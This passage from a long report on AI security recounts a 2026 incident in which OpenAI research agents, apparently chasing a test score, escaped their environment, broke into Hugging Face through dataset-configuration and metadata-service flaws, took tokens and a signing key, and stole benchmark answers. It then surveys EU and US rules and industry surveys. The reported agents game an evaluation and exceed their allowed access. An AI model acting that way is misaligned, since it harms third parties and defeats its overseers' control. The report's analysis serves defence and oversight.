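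Other accounts differ on the details. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counts three partial datasets, all from CyberGym, in a post-mortem summarised by Help Net Security. Copies of the timeline's summary also vary. According to the text skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the five datasets held the tests' solutions, whereas in the version in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, their names and files only suggest a connection.

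Other people could also briefly access some of the stolen material. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes how outside researchers found two public repositories that the agents were using for storage and retrieved 510 of the 544 objects in them, including files from inside Hugging Face. Others may have found the repositories too.

### "No evidence of tampering"

Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces. This does not prove that nobody tampered with them, and the strength of the finding depends on what the company could check.

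The evidence against tampering is strongest for Hugging Face's published software. The company compared the hashes of its packages and container images with the expected values, which would have revealed any altered file unless the agents had changed those values too. It also reviewed the internal repositories that the agents could write to and found no unauthorised changes.

It is harder to be sure that none of the hub's more than three million public models were altered. An intruder with a valid token can make a change that looks like the owner's. The research organisation METR, which investigated the agents' behaviour, found that some of it had not been recorded, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). Tampering seems less likely because the agents were apparently trying to pass the test, and altering a stranger's model would not have helped them.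 Anyone who pinned a model before July can also check it without relying on Hugging Face's word.

### How the account changed

On 16 July Hugging Face did not know whose model was behind the attack. Five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports, and named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. In late August OpenAI said the main model behind the attack was an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

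The first notice described two ways of running code through a dataset, but the timeline corrected this because one of the two flaws only let the agents read files. The first notice also called the company's software "verified clean" without mentioning that the agents had been able to write to some of its source code. The software could still have been clean, but anyone who read only that notice would have underestimated how far the agents got.

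An independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, later found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face users' accounts and sent oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers as early as 13 May, almost two months before the July intrusion. According to *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, researchers saw no evidence of a break-in at that point. OpenAI said it had already disclosed the May event, but the researchers thought the probing went beyond what its August report described.

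Changes like these are normal in an investigation, and Hugging Face published far more than most victims do. Still, much of the account comes from the two companies involved. OpenAI (2026) said on 29 July that the security firm CrowdStrike was helping it check its understanding of what the agents had done in both companies' systems.

### What Hugging Face fixed

| Weakness | Hugging Face's response |
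|---|---|
| A dataset's configuration could make a worker read local files or run code | Closed both routes |
| Programs in the cluster could get their machine's identity from the metadata service | Blocked their access to it throughout the cluster |
| The agents could start a program with full control of its machine | Introduced stricter checks on what may run in the clusters |
| The agents' programs on the machines restarted themselves | Rebuilt the affected machines |
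| The agents held passwords, tokens and a signing key | Replaced these and began replacing others as a precaution |
| A serious alert did not reach the staff on duty | Changed the system to call someone within minutes on any day |

Blocking the metadata service is more valuable than closing the two routes, because it limits any future attacker who takes over a worker, not just one who uses either of those two flaws. Replacing the signing key may not have taken effect everywhere at once. According to trackr.live, some services keep a copy of the list of trusted keys and would accept forged tokens until they updated that copy or the tokens expired.

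Replacing a stolen password also does not reduce excessive permissions. If the connector stayed in the administrators' group, its new credential would be as dangerous as the old one. Reducing permissions across a large company is slow, because somebody has to find out what each service needs, and a mistake can stop the service working. LiteLLM's unrestricted GitHub token was another example of excessive permissions.

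Hugging Face has since used some of what it learned to build a paid service called Nightwatch. Clubic's *Après l'attaque par des agents IA* describes how it monitors corporate customers' accounts for suspicious activity, such as a private dataset becoming public minutes after a login from another continent. Nightwatch may detect the use of stolen customer tokens, but it does not isolate the workers that process datasets.

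### An ordinary break-in or a new kind of attack?

Many security specialists saw little new in the attack. Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* divides it into seven steps and observes that none would have surprised anyone in a security test in 2015. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls the incident a failure of security operations, although he mainly criticises OpenAI's test environment. On this view, AI companies need the same precautions as other software companies: isolating untrusted input, limiting what each credential can do and making credentials expire soon.

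The record strongly supports this as an explanation of what went wrong. Hugging Face agrees that a capable human could have found and used the same flaws. The agents did not exploit any weakness peculiar to machine learning, such as an adversarial example or a backdoor. The missed alert was also an ordinary failure: the monitoring system connected the signals in time, but nobody was called that Saturday, which would have helped a human intruder just as much.

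Others think that an attacker without a human operator changes the problem. Richard Werner of Trend Micro argues in *When the attacker has no human left to catch* that defenders now face something that adapts as it goes and never tires. Hugging Face bases the same argument on volume. Its staff had to find the few actions that worked among thousands that failed, while the agents kept trying new ones.

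A person running one command a minute for eight hours a day would need about 37 working days to match the agents' 17,613 actions. METR estimated that about 700 agents took part, or only about 25 recorded actions each, so much of the speed may have come from the number of agents. Nobody would pay 700 human hackers to steal the answers to a test, though a government could perhaps assemble that many.

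When attacks take little effort to attempt, obscure weaknesses also become more dangerous, just as a prompt injection becomes worth sending even if it rarely works. No single fix would clearly have stopped the agents, since they often tried another approach when one failed.

The agents had sent suspicious files eight weeks earlier and spent most of a day inside before they became administrators, so the idea that they were simply too fast to stop has less support. Their speed and numbers mattered more afterwards, because they made it impractical for Hugging Face to reconstruct the attack by hand.

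Autonomy also weakens a common reason for not investing in security. Practitioners interviewed before 2023 often asked what anyone would gain by attacking their models. The agents were after test answers with no resale value, and they targeted Hugging Face because of what they guessed it stored. A company can no longer rule out an attack just because it has nothing a criminal would want. Such attacks may soon be less unusual. Fortune (2026) reports that earlier the same month, the security company Sysdig documented what it called the first fully autonomous ransomware attack, and then a version aimed at trained AI models.

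The two views lead to mostly the same defences, though the second makes them more urgent. SANS recommends planting fake credentials and fake systems, which are especially useful against agents because agents cannot easily tell them from real ones. No legitimate program has a reason to use a planted password, so an alarm triggered by its use would be reliable even among thousands of failed attempts. Someone would still have to receive the alarm for it to help.

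## How advice became law and how far awareness has risen, 2023 to 2026

By the end of 2023, official guidance recommended precautions such as restricting access and keeping sensitive systems separate, which would have limited the break-in at Hugging Face, but following the guidance was voluntary. The EU has since made security a legal duty for developers of the most capable models. Its security rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, do not apply until December 2027.

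### Shared names for attacks

In Bieringer and colleagues' interviews, a practitioner and the interviewers meant different things by "backdoor". Three free references now make such confusion easier to avoid.

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue dates from 2021 and arranges attacks by stage, from studying a target to causing damage. A security team can use it to plan a mock attack, or to describe a real one in terms other companies will recognise. ATLAS also collects case studies, but some are researchers' demonstrations, so their number doesn't measure how often criminals attack AI. One case study is titled "Tay Poisoning", although the Tay incident may not have involved poisoning.

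The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, published its first list of the ten main risks to language-model applications in August 2023. Developers can use it as a checklist when they review a product or negotiate with a supplier. Prompt injection ranked first in both the 2023 and 2025 editions, while supply-chain weaknesses rose from fifth to third. The ranking reflects the judgement of the specialists who compile it, not a count of attacks.

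NIST's taxonomy (NIST AI 100-2) first appeared in final form in January 2024. It defines each attack and reviews what researchers know about the defences. If a vendor says its filter stops prompt injection, the broadband company can look up how similar filters have failed. It could then use OWASP's list to see what else to check and ATLAS to plan a test. None of the three resources shows how likely an attack is.

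### From the 2023 guidelines to a European standard

In November 2023 the UK's NCSC and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed. The guidelines cover design, development, deployment and operation. Many practitioners had assumed that somebody else was protecting their models. Under the guidelines, suppliers of AI components should take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain and warn them about any risks the supplier can't remove.

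The British government turned this advice into a voluntary code of practice in January 2025. Its 13 principles contain provisions, some worded as requirements ("shall") and others as recommendations ("should"). For example, a developer that uses a poorly documented or poorly secured model shall record why and add other protections. Developers can still download models from unknown sources, but someone has to take responsibility for the decision.

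ETSI, a European standards body, published a technical specification based on the code in April 2025 and a full European standard, EN 304 223, in early 2026. No law requires suppliers to follow the standard, but a customer can require it by contract. Following it does not prove that a company complies with the EU's AI Act. Two other bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards meant for that purpose, and are behind schedule.

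### Who must do what

A law can require a company to be secure, to publish a security plan, or to report an attack. A company can fulfil one of these duties while neglecting the others.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who try to change how they behave. It names data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality, which covers most of the attacks researchers had described by 2017. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices and lifts. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly.

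Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to provide adequate cybersecurity for both the model and its physical infrastructure, assess risks, and report serious incidents. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before that date into line. Publishing a model under an open licence does not exempt its developer, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes.

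The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of this number, C, for a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs about

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

operations. This is above the EU's threshold but below the 10²⁶ in California's law, SB 53, so the same model could fall under one law and escape the other.

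Because "adequate" is vague, the EU published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 that developers can use to show compliance. Arab48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Under the code's security section, each developer states which attackers it intends to stop, including non-state outsiders and its own insiders. These are roughly the attackers that RAND's third level covers. The code exempts a model from its security measures if a more capable one is already free to download, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

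The code also addresses a problem that Mink and colleagues found in many companies, where no one was in charge. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret this part of the code, sets out four responsibilities that a developer must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and checking independently that they do so. The developer must also give the people assigned these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power.

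SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers above its threshold that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from theft. They must follow their own plans or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law sets no minimum level of protection, so a company that commits to very little can still comply.

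California's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied an unreleased model and nobody was hurt, SB 53 would not normally require the company to report it. A company following the EU code would have to report the theft within five days.

| Rule | Who it covers | Must they be secure? | Must they publish a plan? | Must they report attacks? |
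|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No | Not under this article |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk | Yes | No | Yes, if serious |
| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it | Yes, as a way of meeting Article 55 | Sometimes, in summary | Yes, within five days if weights are stolen |
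| SB 53 | Developers of the largest models; the plan only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Only as far as their own plan goes | Yes | Yes, but few thefts qualify |
| UK code and ETSI standard | Anyone who chooses to follow them | Not by law | No | Not by law |

These rules do little to protect much of the supply chain. The strictest AI rules protect the weights of a few companies, but the attacks that have reached the most organisations came through packages and build pipelines. Neither article would bind the broadband company over its customer-service chatbot, though general laws on personal data and network security would still apply. LiteLLM is a gateway rather than a model, so Article 55 does not cover it. The EU's general law on software security, the Cyber Resilience Act, will cover some commercial packages, but its main duties do not apply yet.

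### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, explains that it can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine developers. For a company with yearly worldwide turnover T, the maximum fine for breaking these rules is

max(€15 million, 0.03 × T)

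A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. For a company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which could ruin a start-up.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first requests for information later that month. Mätzler dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He is a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, so he may have seen the letters. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed the requests that day.

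The Commission sent AI developers two separate sets of requests, according to Mondaq. One asked how they protect their models from physical, human and AI-related threats, whether outsiders evaluate the models, and how they monitor how the models are used. The Commission did not say how many companies received it. The other was about copyright and went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Many reports, however, say that the Commission questioned more than 30 companies about security.

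In October Virkkunen told the German news agency dpa that the Commission had asked OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, among others, for information (*Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Constantin adds that the Commission asked whether the companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that by late November the Commission also wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed.

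The Commission had not announced a formal case by early December. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expected proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the answers.

A case under the AI Act would have to overcome the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Huxiu argues that this leaves a gap for unreleased models, and OpenAI has said that the main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal one. But according to Arab48, Virkkunen says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that letting agents escape could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

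The companies have a serious argument based on the law's wording. If it succeeds, the law would offer the least protection at the stage when agents escaped from testing and when a new model's weights may be most valuable to a thief. Signatories to the code of practice are expected to protect unreleased weights, but signing is voluntary.

The AI Office also has few people to check what companies tell it. Of its 140 staff, 40 worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A regulation that took effect on 10 August sets out how the Commission can appoint independent experts and how developers must give it access to a model, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Several civil-society groups have urged the EU to develop its own ability to verify developers' claims, because the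 most demanding duties depend largely on what companies declare about themselves.

### The US government's ban on DeepSeek

The United States has no equivalent of Article 55, but its government can refuse to use suppliers it distrusts. A 2018 law lets a council of agencies recommend removing a supplier for security reasons. Three officials can then issue orders, one each for civilian agencies, defence and intelligence. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG* traces the law to a 2017 ban on products from the Russian security company Kaspersky. Nobody issued an order under the 2018 law until September 2025.

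On 24 July 2026 Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, signed an order requiring civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they already had. The order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", as quoted in Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). It does not bind private companies or individuals outside government work. Agencies could request an exception within 60 days, and Homeland Security must review the order every year, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026).

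Most of the order's reasons concern DeepSeek's own online service. The service stores data in China, where the government has broad powers to obtain it, and the order warns that officials' prompts could provide intelligence on American citizens or programmes. The department also wrote that the models themselves might contain malware or other weaknesses. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) notes that the department cited research on flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

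An agency that ran DeepSeek's published weights on its own isolated machines would not send its prompts to China, so the main argument for the ban would not apply. Flaws in a phone app are also poor evidence about the weights. But nobody can prove that a model is free of backdoors, so the government would still have some reason for caution. That argument could apply to any model from a supplier it distrusts. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* points out that some of the order's privacy concerns could also apply to American models.

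The ban on products built with DeepSeek may be the hardest part to carry out. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train smaller models that other companies had built. A software supplier might use one of these, or a later version under another name, without knowing where it came from. Contractors whose contracts contain the relevant clause must make a reasonable inquiry, including into subcontractors' products, and have three business days to report anything they find. An AI bill of materials would help if it recorded the model's history.

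The order took effect in July, but Homeland Security did not publish it until 20 October, so contractors had no public notice for almost three months. Separate orders from the Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence also exclude DeepSeek. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) says neither gives detailed reasons, and the civilian order is broader because it includes products built with DeepSeek. Some agencies had acted much earlier. The Pentagon's information systems agency began blocking DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*.

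The administration has relied on promises from American developers. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that commits the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would break no law. An external auditor could still provide evidence that is missing today.

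### What surveys show about awareness

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 suggest that companies worry more about AI security than the practitioners interviewed before 2023 did. Worrying takes less effort than writing a policy, and writing a policy costs less than buying protection and testing it. The surveys cover some of these steps better than others.

The World Economic Forum surveyed 409 business and security leaders for its *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025*, and 804 in 92 countries for the 2026 edition. The British government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025* used a random sample that included 2,180 businesses. Two other surveys come from security vendors. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* covers 600 organisations that had suffered a breach, and Thales's *2025 Data Threat Report* covers more than 3,100 IT and security professionals.

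| Step | What respondents reported | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | Risks from weaknesses in AI had increased over the past year | 87% | World Economic Forum, 2026 |
| Written policy | The organisation had a finished policy for governing AI | 37% | IBM (vendor), 2025 |
| Money | The organisation was investing in security tools specific to AI | 73% | Thales (vendor), 2025 |
| Checks before use | The organisation had a process for assessing the security of AI tools | 64% | World Economic Forum, 2026 |
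| Checks on suppliers | The business had formally reviewed the security risks from its immediate suppliers | 14% | UK government, 2025 |
| Controls tested | An outsider had tried to attack the organisation's AI system | No figure | None of these surveys |

The strongest sign of progress is the 64%, because the same question had produced only 37% a year earlier. If both groups had been random samples, the standard error of the difference would have been about

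√(0.37 × 0.63 / 409 + 0.64 × 0.36 / 804) ≈ 0.029

or 2.9 percentage points. The rise of 27 points is about nine times that, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the groups were not random, and a change in who answered could account for part of the rise. The 64% also includes 24% that assessed a tool only once. An assessment made before a package receives a malicious update, as LiteLLM did, says nothing about the new version.

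Britain's 14% is much lower partly because most British businesses are small, while the Forum mainly surveys senior people at larger organisations. The British question also covers suppliers of every kind, so a business could answer yes if it had checked its payroll company but not its AI provider. Neither survey shows how many ordinary businesses have checked the AI they use.

IBM's figures show how far a policy can be from a working control. Only 34% of the organisations with a policy regularly looked for AI tools that staff were using without permission, which is about 13% of the whole sample:

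0.37 × 0.34 ≈ 0.13

All of these organisations had suffered a breach, so they may be less careful than average. The policies also covered AI governance in general and may not have addressed poisoned data or malicious packages.

Evidence on spending is weaker still. Thales counted any company that spent new money or moved money from elsewhere as investing, so a small trial and a large programme both count. Thales also sells data-security products and benefits if customers think their competitors are buying them. A more useful survey would record what share of an AI project's budget went on security and whether that share had changed.

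Kaspersky (2026) reports that supply-chain attacks were the most commonly reported threat, faced by 31% of companies in the previous 12 months, but that only 9% of respondents ranked them as the most dangerous. These figures cover supply chains in general, not just AI. The company's press release omits the sample size and exact questions, and pairs five of its six recommendations with a Kaspersky product.

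The two figures also do not prove that companies underestimate the risk. A common attack can still do less damage than ransomware, for instance. The 9% also depends on how many threats were on the list. If respondents had picked one of ten at random, each threat would have received about 10%. Nor is the 9% a measured increase from the zero in Kumar and colleagues' interviews, because the two studies asked different people different questions.

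The largest gap in the evidence is in testing, which was rare among the practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed. None of the surveys in the table covered it, so they cannot show whether testing has become common or whether companies have mostly added policies and products that no one has tried to break.
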